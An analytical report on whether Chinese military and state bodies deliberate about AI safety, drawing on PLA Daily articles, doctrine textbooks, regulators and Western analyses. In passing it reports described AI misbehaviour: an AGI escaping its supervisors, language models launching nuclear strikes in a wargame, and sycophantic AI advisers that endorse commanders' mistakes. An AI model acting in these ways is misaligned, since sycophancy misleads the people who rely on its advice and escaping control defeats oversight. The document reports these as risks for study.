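# Evidence on Safety Deliberation in Chinese Military and State AI Development

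## The claim, the institutions and how the evidence is judged

China is the chief competitor of the United States in advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In 2017 its government published a plan to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are working towards "intelligentization", their word for a stage of modernization in which AI goes into weapons, command and planning. Safety deliberation means that people inside these institutions name a danger, disagree about it and propose what to do. Observers dispute how much of this happens in China. The dispute matters in other countries too, because a common argument against slowing their own AI development assumes that China has no such deliberation, or none of consequence.

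### The claim and its three versions

*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) sets out the argument as people around the AI industry tend to put it: America must slow down before it builds a machine intelligence that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Thompson adds that people who defend this reasoning often begin by saying they are not China experts. Politicians use a shorter form of the argument. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that the country would lose its edge over China if it adopted a moratorium. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) relayed his remark in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

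The claim depends mainly on the premise that "China won't" slow down. Its proponents usually argue that the Chinese state, army and technology firms are bound together. In its strongest form, the argument is that the Communist Party sets the aims of the army, the ministries and the companies, and that whatever a civilian laboratory invents passes to the PLA. On this view, no independent court, newspaper or union can object on grounds of danger, and worried engineers or officers have nowhere to take their concerns. Proponents conclude that nobody in China can decide to slow down, and that a country that waits for such a decision only gives away its lead.

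Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, two executives of Palantir, an American company that sells software to armed forces, make the military version of the claim in their book *The Technological Republic*. The company posted a summary in April 2026 that, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*, warns that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about building advanced AI weapons. That sentence names no country, but Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Karp elsewhere naming China and Russia. The passage criticizes employees in American firms who resist military work, which matters when weighing it as a statement about China.

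Mayer (2025) makes the same argument in an academic article, *Codifying intelligentized warfare*. He argues that the PLA works under fewer ethical and legal limits than democratic armies and benefits from civilian breakthroughs, creating an "asymmetry of restraint" that could let Beijing field immature but useful systems sooner. The support for this is thin. The article is only a few pages long, and for the statement that Beijing faces fewer limits it cites a summary of NATO's AI strategy rather than a source about China.

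The policy case comes from someone with better credentials, Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing will not bargain in good faith over AI safety, because it worries more about falling behind than about dangerous models in the wrong hands. At the one official dialogue, in 2024, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. McGuire also thinks no one could verify an agreement, and concludes that the United States should widen its lead until Beijing has a reason to negotiate seriously.

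These authors are making different claims, and each needs different evidence.

The no-debate version holds that nobody in the system raises safety at all. Karp and Zamiska come close to saying this, as did the Oxford researcher Jeffrey Ding in 2019. *In race to dominate AI, US researchers debate collaboration with China*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quoted him as saying that debate over AI ethics was "completely off limits" for Chinese scientists. A single real disagreement is enough to refute this version, and *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) describes one among civilian scientists. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Gao Wen, a senior government adviser, called human-level general AI a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and Zhou Bowen, the head of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, argued for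 an urgent shift of research towards safety. Sheehan dates the first public worries among elite scientists to around 2020, so Ding may well have been right at the time. The conference evidence doesn't show whether the army debates safety.

The no-effect version of the claim is that people do discuss safety, but the discussion changes nothing. This is close to McGuire's position. It is harder to refute because that would take evidence that discussion led someone to delay, narrow or stop something.

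The weaker-debate version of the claim compares China with the United States. Wang (2026) makes this comparison carefully in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, arguing that American courts, companies, journalists, researchers and campaign groups all press on AI policy and disagree with one another. In China, Wang argues, experts may advise and citizens may complain within permitted bounds, but they form no independent centres of pressure. Testing the comparison requires evidence about both countries, and a weaker debate may still reach similar conclusions. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports official pushback against calls for a slowdown, but finds that Chinese technology and policy circles reacted with scepticism short of rejection, much like the American reaction.

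### Who decides what

The PLA answers directly to the Chinese Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, a party body that Xi Jinping chairs, with no ministry in between. On the civilian side, the party's top leaders used to leave AI largely to the internet regulator, which treated it as a matter of managing public opinion. In *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), Matt Sheehan says this changed in 2023, when the Politburo and the Central Committee began to treat AI as a question of national power and wanted to be directly involved. In July 2024 a major party document called for an oversight system for AI safety. A later high-level text, analysed in *AI Safety in China #20*, gave more detail and mentioned early risk warning and emergency response.

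Authority is scattered among institutions below the party's leadership. Most of the entries here come from *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of government-linked institutions that do safety work.

| Body | Role in AI | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Main regulator of the internet, data and AI, and chief online censor | A public release: companies need its review before they offer generative AI to the public |
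| TC260 | Standards committee under the CAC | Nothing by itself, though its standards shape the CAC's review |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Its think tank, CAICT, has evaluated AI systems since 2018 | Little through those evaluations, which firms probably join to impress customers |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Its expert committee wrote ethical norms for AI in 2021 | Nothing through the norms, which are soft law |
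| State-backed laboratories, such as the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Lab and Peng Cheng Lab | Research, large models, computing power, safety tests | Their own projects |
| Private firms, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu | Build and release models | Their own releases, within bounds that the state sets |

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a censorship office, holds the only clear veto. It can block products for the public but not what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) builds for itself.

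Sheehan reports that several parts of the state compete to lead on AI governance, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the state acts with a single will. This competition also helps explain why China was slow to create a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. China eventually set up an arrangement called CnAISDA, which, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), raised the standing of a few well-connected advisers: Yao, the former diplomat Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet.

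Sheehan judges that advisers of this kind have more influence than their American peers, while company executives have less. One such adviser, Gao Wen, directs Peng Cheng Lab, which has close links to the military, and led the Politburo's study session on AI in 2018. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper arguing that a self-improving general AI would end in catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. The paper came three years after the session, so it isn't evidence of what he told the Politburo.

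### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the policy of making civilian technology, firms and universities serve military needs, and the reverse. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces its roots to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present strategy in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to defence policy. Its two main parts are closer ties between the sectors, which are meant to move technology from civilian organisations to the PLA, and procurement reforms, which are meant to let civilian firms compete for defence contracts. Beijing now uses the term less in public, for unclear reasons, but the policy's goals have not changed.

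Military-civil fusion is a strategy, and no single statute requires every company to take part. However, the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and the National Defence Mobilization Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian resources during a mobilization.

American accounts often describe a tighter relationship. The Washington Times (2024) wrote that military-civil fusion "has forced cooperation" between businesses and the government. Axios' *The devil's bargain for AI companies working in China* (2018), reporting on a speech by a vice-president of Tsinghua University, called collaboration with the military the default in China. At the time, Google was pulling out of a Pentagon drone project because of a staff revolt.

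To find out who supplies the PLA, McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards that it published in 2023 and 2024. Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract. Close to three-quarters of the 338 that won two or more reported no state ownership, though state-owned groups and defence-linked institutes held eleven of the top fifteen places. The bidders had ordinary commercial motives: subsidies, better margins than in civilian markets, and access to later contracts that the PLA never advertises. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, from the same research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the PLA's requests for proposals are strikingly explicit about sensitive capabilities, probably because the PLA wants to reach commercial vendors outside the old defence industry.

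The army's advertising for contractors counts against the idea of universal compulsion, because it would have little need to advertise if it could order any company to work for it. But award notices don't show which companies declined to work for the army or which work under classified contracts. McFaul and colleagues also cannot say whether fusion policy caused the pattern, and they think many of the apparently private vendors have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

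The state's control over companies is clearer when it stops them from doing something. Wang recounts how the authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while they investigated its sale to Meta, and then blocked the deal. Jack Ma, the country's most famous entrepreneur, withdrew from public view for years after he criticised financial regulators. The premise that no part of the system can act independently is about right for open conflicts with the central government, but too strong for everyday contracting, where firms choose what to bid for.

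### What *anquan* means

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. An English text that reports Chinese concern about "AI safety" may therefore refer to safety, security or both. Sheehan writes "safety/security" wherever the context doesn't make clear which is meant.

The word *anquan* often means political or national security. For years Chinese leaders have repeated a phrase about keeping AI *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Sheehan judges from the context that they meant national security and sovereign control of the technology more than whether a system behaves as its designers intend.

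It can also mean control of content. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines a national *anquan* standard for generative AI that took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but it has force in practice because developers must satisfy the CAC's standards before they can legally launch a model in China. It lists 31 risks, with breaches of "core socialist values" at the top, and requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it every month. CSET's translators say that an earlier draft, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, deals with some cybersecurity problems but mainly with output that the party finds objectionable. Such output ranges from pornography and defamation to criticism of the party's monopoly on power.

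Another meaning is technical safety as Western debate usually understands it, which covers systems that fail, help someone build a weapon, or escape human control. Translators can hide this meaning as easily as exaggerate it. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) uses "security" in a passage about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the views of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, where most English writers would say "safety".

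The ambiguity has produced a dispute over a pledge on AI *anquan* that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a strong similarity between the pledge and international thinking about catastrophic risk. The China Media Project objects that ten of the seventeen companies contributed to the content standard, and that the pledge probably uses *anquan* as the standard does.

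The meaning of *anquan* in a document can sometimes be inferred from the hazards listed with it and from where it appears in the text. Sheehan interprets the party's 2024 call for AI oversight this way. The clause appears among provisions on food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosecurity, while AI-generated content is covered in a different section, so *anquan* here most likely refers to large-scale threats to the public. The text does not specify which threats.

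The meanings overlap in one place for reasons unrelated to language. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point out that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control. A party that insists on commanding everything has its own motive for fearing such an AI, and that fear can be sincere even if it doesn't resemble the concern of a safety researcher in London or San Francisco.

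### Four questions for any piece of evidence

Newspapers, treaty votes, contracts and laboratory papers are hard to compare directly. Putting the same questions to each of them helps.

1. Does anyone name a danger, and which one?
2. Do identifiable parties disagree about it?
3. Does any office have the power to act on it?
4. Did anyone delay, narrow or stop something as a result?

A yes to the first two questions is enough to refute the claim that there is no debate. Refuting the claim that debate has no effect also requires a yes to the fourth. Testing the claim that debate is weaker in China than in a rival country requires asking all four questions about that country too.

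China's 2023 rules on generative AI show that disagreement inside the Chinese system can change an outcome. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) drafted strict rules to stop language models from saying things the party forbids. Other parts of the bureaucracy, concerned about the economy and competition with the United States, pushed back, and the CAC, which had the power to decide, weakened the text. In the interview with Colville, Sheehan describes this as a clear case of one part of the state checking another. However, the objections weakened controls on the technology rather than limiting the technology itself, and the danger those controls addressed was political speech.

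### Cheap statements and costly acts

Much of the open evidence consists of people saying things. How much a statement tells depends on how likely the speaker was to make it anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, makes this exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the concern is real ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a one in four chance (odds of 1 to 3) that senior Chinese officials worry enough about losing control of AI to give something up to prevent it. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

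In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of advanced AI from a summit in Britain. Sheehan notes that the declaration placed no new requirements on signatories, and that Beijing also had another reason to take part, because it feared being excluded from international rule-making. If worried officials would sign with probability 0.95 and unworried ones with probability 0.85, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12. Multiplying the prior odds by this gives 0.37 to 1, a probability of 27 per cent, which is two points higher than before.

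Suppose the CAC holds back a leading Chinese model for six months because it failed a test for loss of control, and American rivals pull further ahead in the meantime. Even worried officials might do this with a probability of only 0.20, and unworried officials with a probability of perhaps 0.02, using safety as a cover for some other quarrel. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the posterior odds are 3.3 to 1 and the reader's estimate rises from 25 per cent to 77.

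Ten statements that are easy to make, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.12, would bring the reader to about even odds, but only if they were independent of one another. If ten officials repeat a line from the same party document, their statements should count more like one statement than ten.

The intended audience also affects how much weight a statement deserves as evidence. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* relies mostly on Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches to Chinese audiences that were not promoted abroad. A wish to reassure foreigners is a poor explanation for remarks that foreigners were unlikely to hear. Sheehan and Singer apply a similar test to a catalogue of AI risks that TC260 published in September 2025. Its official English translation suggests that it was partly meant for foreign readers. But the CAC released it at a domestic cybersecurity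 event rather than at the United Nations the following week, and the first edition had already led to Chinese technical standards. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the catalogue is aimed mainly at people in China who will have to act on it.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Chinese policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, as leaders have changed their minds about how far ahead or behind the country is. A strict document written when leaders were confident is therefore weak evidence about policy when they were worried about falling behind.

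### Censorship and secrecy

Censorship distorts the public record in both directions. Wang lists articles that Chinese censors have removed, including some that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools and others that warned of falling quality in creative work. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised surveillance and a proposed national online identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Worries about job losses and scams are still published, especially when the writer presents them as concerns about responsible governance. The lack of published objections on a subject is therefore poor evidence that nobody objects, and any that do appear are at least ones the censors tolerated. Censorship also affects surveys. In one that Wang cites, 69 per cent of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35 per cent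 of Americans, but the Chinese respondents had formed their opinions from filtered news.

Military writing is harder to interpret. Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, found no public PLA policy on the subject, because the army treats its plans for new technology as state secrets. Policy recommendations are left to the party, so a PLA researcher who is uneasy about who answers for an autonomous weapon's mistakes will tend to summarise Western scholars who share that concern. Metcalf advises reading several sources together and asking why an author raises one issue and passes over another. This approach is sensible and probably unavoidable, but it makes it easy for readers to find what they expected, since a summary of foreign worries might express the researcher's own view or might only report other people's.

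Other records also have gaps. McFaul and colleagues had no classified contracts to work from. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* reports that China's standards body now often waits months before publishing the full text of a new AI safety standard.

In the worked example, seeing no costly acts of restraint would lower the reader's estimate from 25 per cent to 21 if every such act became public, but only to 24 if three in four stayed secret. An empty record is therefore weak evidence that Chinese officials never exercise restraint. It is also not reassuring, because the same secrecy would hide a weapon that the PLA rushed into service over its own engineers' objections.

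## What the Chinese military's newspaper and doctrine say about human control

The PLA is secretive about new technology, but its daily newspaper shows what the army's leadership is prepared to tell its own troops about AI. The PLA Daily (*Jiefangjun Bao*) dates from 1956 and is the official organ of the Central Military Commission. Its readers are mainly serving soldiers and members of the People's Armed Police. Everything in it requires institutional approval, so it can't show what individual officers believe.

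### How often the paper insists on human command

For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. He selected about 57,000 that deal with AI, command or party control and searched their full text for Chinese keywords and combinations of phrases that appear close together. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human commander, rather than a machine, the final decision or the responsibility for it. Typical wording was "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". No human reader or automated classifier assigned the categories.

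| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Affirm the commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Affirmations as a share of AI coverage | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |
| Link AI to training data or data quality | 9 | 77 | 8.6 times |

The counts are Lim's, and the shares are calculated from them. He is right that the newspaper repeats the message more often, but most of the rise from 45 to 153 comes from growth in its AI coverage. Had the share stayed at its 2018 level, the 2,513 articles of 2025 would have included about 117 affirmations. Of the 108 extra articles, about 72 reflect more writing about AI and about 36 reflect a greater tendency to make the point.

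Even that tendency is uncertain. Lim notes that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, and measured against those articles alone, the share rose by little more than a tenth. If the articles were independent draws from a larger pool, chance would produce a gap as wide as the one between 4.7 and 6.1 per cent about one time in ten. It is safer to conclude that the army maintained its position on human control while its enthusiasm for AI grew. That is still informative, because an army preparing its officers to hand decisions to machines would probably have dropped that position.

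Keyword counts have other limits. A search for "human-in-the-loop" returns articles that endorse the idea, summarise an American directive or mention the phrase in passing. A rise may also reflect the spread of a fashionable term. Lim reports that the opposite view, that AI could take over from commanders, gets almost no support in the newspaper, but he gives no count for it. Because one institution approves every article, the 153 affirmations are much closer to one statement than to 153 independent ones. Lim accepts this and treats the repetition as evidence of "institutional commitment", not of sincerity, meaning that the army has authorised this position for more than eight years and has declined to revise it.

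The position is also useful to the army whether or not the army believes it. In March 2026 a journalist asked Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's Ministry of National Defense, about reports that Washington had demanded unrestricted military use of American companies' AI. In the ministry's statement, *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, Jiang replied that letting algorithms decide who lives and dies erodes the ethical limits on war. Criticising the United States in these terms gives the army a reason to keep its own newspaper consistent with them.

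### How much control the commander keeps

A commander can hold "final authority" without approving each shot. Lim finds that PLA Daily writers discuss autonomy using the scale of human in, on and out of the loop. A human in the loop approves each action, a human on the loop supervises and can intervene, and a human out of the loop has no part once the system has started. These writers accept that commanders may delegate limited autonomy to a system as long as the commanders can still step in.

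*人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (Iida 飯田, 2020), a Japanese study of how the PLA expects AI to affect war, reports that PLA writers expected AI and human commanders to make decisions jointly and make up for each other's weaknesses. They expected unmanned systems to do most of the fighting, while people withdrew from the front to decide strategy and command campaigns. A general who orders a drone swarm into an area and can recall it has kept final authority in this sense, even if the drones pick their own targets.

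PLA authors have disagreed in print about how much combat to leave to unmanned systems. Metcalf describes a March 2021 PLA Daily column on whether these systems would take the leading role in future wars. One contributor, Liang, thought they would eventually carry out nearly all combat, so that very few people would die in wars. The other, Hong, rejected this, arguing that fighting from a distance makes it easier to start a war and weakens moral restraint, and citing the civilians killed by American drones. Hong concluded that humans had to keep the "right to fire", which is a stricter requirement than being able to recall a swarm. The column ended without a verdict and with a note that many questions remained open.

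Metcalf takes the column as a sign that the PLA, and by extension the party, had not made up its mind. He may be right, but he also describes the newspaper as a forum for "regimented discussion", and an editor can commission two opposing views as a teaching device. Either way, the column refutes the claim that nobody in the Chinese military may question autonomous weapons, because the editors printed the objection in the army's own newspaper and left it unanswered.

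Seven weeks later, a forum page in the PLA Daily (2021) made the strongest argument on the other side, based on speed. According to the page, the time armies needed to observe a target, make sense of it, decide and act fell from about three days in the Gulf War of 1991 to about three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones that both found and struck targets made the process almost immediate. PLA Daily (2021) concluded that decisions based only on a commander's experience now look slow-witted.

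The word "alone" leaves room for a commander who decides with a machine's help. But a person who must confirm every action will be the slowest part of a cycle that lasts seconds, and affirming the commander's authority does not remove that time pressure. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found PLA Daily authors who hold that AI cannot fully replace humans, though some of them expect its share of decisions to grow in phases.

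The subject also comes up outside the PLA Daily, in *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024), part of a series in the navy's newspaper meant to help sailors understand intelligent warfare.

### The dangers that PLA authors describe

In April 2020, well before the current generation of chatbots, the PLA Daily published an article by Wu and Qiao, translated in part by Metcalf, that warned of an "ethical black hole" in intelligentized warfare. Wu and Qiao feared that soldiers who spend long periods on a virtual battlefield would lose their moral bearings, that cheap, quick operations would make wars more frequent, and that an outmatched enemy would turn to terrorism. Their most practical worry was that when a weapon can identify and judge for itself, blame for a mistake spreads across its designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors,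 until it is hard to hold anyone to account. They proposed more research.

Responsibility was again central to an article that the newspaper published on 31 December 2024. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, a reprint from the South China Morning Post, reports the article's warning that a commander would rely on a system whose errors nobody could see or would answer for. The article attributed this danger to the fact that AI operates within boundaries its algorithms set in advance, that its reasoning is a "black box", and that it cannot reflect on what it has done or take responsibility for it. A human commander, it argued, can revise a plan when circumstances change.

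The remedy was a division of labour in which "humans plan and AI executes". Machines would analyse data and suggest actions, and human commanders would make the final decisions. These two instructions don't fit together as neatly as the article implies, because executing a plan can include choosing when and at what to fire. The slogan settles who designs the operation but not who approves each strike. Much of the article is also about winning. It values human commanders for their creativity and their ability to exploit an enemy's weaknesses, but that reason for keeping them would weaken as machines improved. The argument from responsibility would still apply, because even a more capable machine couldn't be put on trial.

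Three weeks later the newspaper gave a full page to a much more searching essay. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) considered how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence, would change war. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng belong to the College of Joint Operations at the PLA's National Defense University, which trains the army's most senior commanders. Hu, who held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system, so his doubts about the technology don't come from unfamiliarity with it. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", but Rong and Hu spelled it out once and then used the English acronym, which their translator takes as a sign that they meant the more radical idea of human-level AI.

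The essay describes several ways in which AGI could make war more likely or harder to control:

- Accurate predictions reduce miscalculation, but they can also make leaders overconfident and tempt them into desperate gambles.
- AGI favours the attacker, so the best defence becomes to strike first.
- AGI spreads more easily than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Because some countries lag behind others, somebody will probably send immature AGI weapons into battle.
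- A more intelligent system may escape the supervision of a less intelligent one. Here Rong and Hu cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who has said that he knows of no case in which the less intelligent party stayed in control.

Rong and Hu also described a dilemma about deterrence. They wrote that an army's threats lose much of their force if it refuses to let AGI fire weapons on its own authority, but allowing this puts human life in the hands of a machine. They left the question open, but mentioned an experiment in which large language models playing a wargame launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral position. As a general remedy, they said AI must remain under human control and be "aligned" to human values, with stronger oversight. They wrote that the PLA should "boldly embrace it and maintain caution", learn to work with AGI, and prepare for an enemy to use it in a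 surprise attack.

This essay is hard to reconcile with Mayer's claim nine months later that the PLA treats AGI as an extension of intelligentization, "not as an ethical dilemma". Mayer also expected Beijing to gain from fielding immature systems early, but two professors at the PLA's top academy had already listed immature systems on the battlefield as a danger.

The article is weak evidence for much more than that, though. Many of its concerns come from Western sources, probably through press reports. It credits the wargame experiment to Cornell University, a common error in news coverage. The researchers came from Stanford, Georgia Tech and elsewhere, and Cornell only hosts the website where they posted the paper. Some of the article's reasoning is also loose. The translator found it strange that the article used the risk of people misusing AI in a moment of passion as a reason to keep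 people in control of it.

The newspaper's editor, Ye Chaoyang, drew a different lesson in an afterword on the same page, writing that technological development is unstoppable, that "no one can halt it", and that victory would go to whoever saw the trends most clearly. Readers could take from the page both reasons for caution and an instruction to move faster. The essay did not start a visible discussion. According to its translator, PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of models from DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company.

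In June 2026, PLA Daily returned to the subject of AI safety with an article about the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, which Liu reported on in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. The danger was that an AI adviser would endorse a commander's mistake. During training, algorithms and human feedback reward answers that people like. In use, the system then reinforces the commander's prejudices, distorts its assessments to fit a choice already made, and neglects the alternatives. The article warned that this could lead to worse tactical and strategic miscalculation, heavier losses and more collateral damage, and called for action to protect PLA operations.

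This article is more technically specific than the earlier warnings, and it exposes a weakness in the safeguard PLA authors had insisted on for years, that a human makes the final decision. That safeguard gives little protection against sycophancy, which corrupts the advice on which the human decides. A commander with full authority to reject a machine's recommendations may never do so, because the machine has learned to recommend what the commander already favoured.

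### The purges and the missing link

Frightened subordinates can mislead a commander in the same way as a sycophantic AI system, and PLA officers have reason to be frightened. On 24 January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. That left the commission with two of its seven members: Xi Jinping and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the military's key leadership posts had permanent holders.

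No outsider knows why the two men fell from power. Some analysts suggest that they clashed with Xi over the pace of modernization because they thought political deadlines could not produce real skill in joint operations. If so, senior officers argued for slower modernization and may have lost their careers for it. But this explanation is speculative, and the reported quarrel was about modernization in general, not the safety of AI.

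Lim focuses on how the purges affect data. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a motive to report that their units are ready and their exercises went well, even when this is untrue. If those reports feed an AI system that advises on readiness, logistics or personnel, the system will learn from false information and present it as precise. The problem is smaller for systems that rely mainly on sensors, such as those that recognise targets or track submarines. It is greatest for decision aids, which some analysts of Chinese procurement think the leadership wants as a substitute for weak officers.

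The PLA Daily covers both halves of this problem, flawed AI data and false reporting. Lim counted about 340 articles that link AI to training data, sampling or data quality, including 71 in the first half of 2026. Some are technically sophisticated. One warned that a model with skewed training data might direct fire at secondary targets, and others described systems that score well in evaluation but perform badly in use. The newspaper also publishes 50 to 70 articles a year about false or concealed reporting. The phrase for "data fabrication" appeared 24 times between January and June 2026, compared with six times in all of 2025.

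Yet Lim found no article raising the possibility that false reports by soldiers under political pressure might corrupt the army's own AI. He tried several searches, pairing terms for false reporting with terms for AI, training data, poisoned data and pressure on those who report. The articles that contained both were about fraud in civilian statistics, an enemy's manipulation of data, or technical flaws in datasets.

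Lim offers two readings of the silence. The weaker is that PLA authors may see the connection but can't publish it, because they would have to name the chairman's own campaign as the cause. The stronger is that the institution has not recognised the problem. Lim says open sources can't settle which is right, and his argument doesn't depend on the stronger reading.

The weaker reading has better support. At the end of 2025 the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary regulations that warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". The leadership therefore knows that units fake their results, and the newspaper discusses training data in such detail that some of its contributors have probably worked out what this means for the data.

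Lim goes further and argues that an army cannot address a problem it cannot name in public discussion. That claim is too strong, because an engineer could improve the quality of readiness data in a classified report without mentioning the purges. A keyword search might also miss an author who made the point indirectly by writing about a foreign army, which Metcalf considers normal in PLA writing on sensitive subjects. The silence does show a limit on public deliberation. PLA authors can discuss a danger in detail when its cause is an algorithm, an enemy or a careless technician, but apparently not when its cause is the party leader.

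### What the army teaches its senior officers

The *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook on planning and conducting war, carries more authority than newspaper articles, which do not bind anyone. China's National Defense University issued the 2020 edition in August of that year. Joel Wuthnow, an American specialist on the PLA, compared it with the 2017 edition in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook*. He describes such books as teaching materials for officers of senior colonel rank and above, but does not call them doctrine. The textbook's authors probably had access to the classified guidelines that serve as China's formal military strategy, so the book is a useful but indirect guide to official thinking.

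The postscript explains that the revision was needed partly because the form of war is shifting from "informationization", which is built on networks and digital communications, towards intelligentization. A new section on the character of modern war describes the "rapid development of military intelligentization". Most chapters on the individual services now list intelligentized capabilities to develop. For example, the navy chapter calls for intelligentized equipment, and the logistics chapter calls for unmanned support.

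Mayer sees a "decisive doctrinal turn" in this, with intelligentized warfare as the dominant model of future conflict. Wuthnow, however, concludes in China Brief that the 2020 edition is not a fundamental rethinking of strategy. It is ten pages longer than its predecessor and has almost the same structure. It still prepares officers to fight "informationized local wars", in which intelligentized features are becoming more apparent.

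Mayer finds that the book recognises a need for flexibility but presents AI as a way to speed up centralised decisions, not as a reason to give subordinates or machines more freedom. The book also ties intelligentization to the party's "absolute leadership" of the armed forces. This amounts to a doctrine of human control by those at the top. Neither Mayer nor Wuthnow reports a rule on which decisions a machine may take, or a test that a weapon must pass before an officer may trust it.

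The 2020 edition also has a new section on wartime political work, the party's efforts to guide the thinking of the troops and keep its own organisation strong within the ranks. According to Wuthnow, the edition justifies the section partly by the changing character of war, on the grounds that informationized and intelligentized conflict intensifies an enemy's psychological warfare and attempts to incite defections. It therefore treats new technology as a threat to the party's hold on its soldiers, and closer political supervision as the response.

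### Party control as a reason to distrust machines

Some analysts think the party's need to control the army gives it a separate reason to be wary of autonomous weapons. Metcalf makes the fullest case. The PLA belongs to the party, and its writing on military ethics centers on obedience to the party. Political work, discipline and indoctrination all act on people, but the operator of an autonomous weapon at some point hands control to software. Metcalf says current PLA doctrine does not accept that handover. The army wants the advantages of autonomy while the party demands absolute control, and Metcalf calls the attempt to have both "squaring the circle".

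PLA authors rarely argue for human command in terms of party control. Metcalf found that none of his sources on AI ethics discussed party considerations. In Lim's much larger collection, arguments for human command made in operational terms outnumber those made in terms of party control by well over 20 to one. PLA authors write about the commander, the battlefield and the chain of command, and they argue that only a person can be held responsible for decisions in war.

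Metcalf suggests that the party may be absent from these texts because everybody takes its role for granted. Lim warns against reading too much into the ratio, since professional responsibility and party control are not separate in the PLA. He adds that defending the commander's authority can protect the officer corps from political interference. Both points are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to test. If frequent mentions of the party would support it and their absence can be explained away, the texts on AI are not evidence for or against it. The case for the theory rests on how the institution is built and what the party demands of it elsewhere.

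The same wish for control can also be a reason to adopt machines. Mayer argues that AI could strengthen the party's control by letting senior leaders follow operations in detail. A machine has no faction or private ambition, and an enemy might hack it but can't persuade it to defect. A leader who has removed most of his high command may find that attractive. The wish for control therefore predicts opposition to machines that act independently of the centre, but not to machines that help the centre do without its officers.

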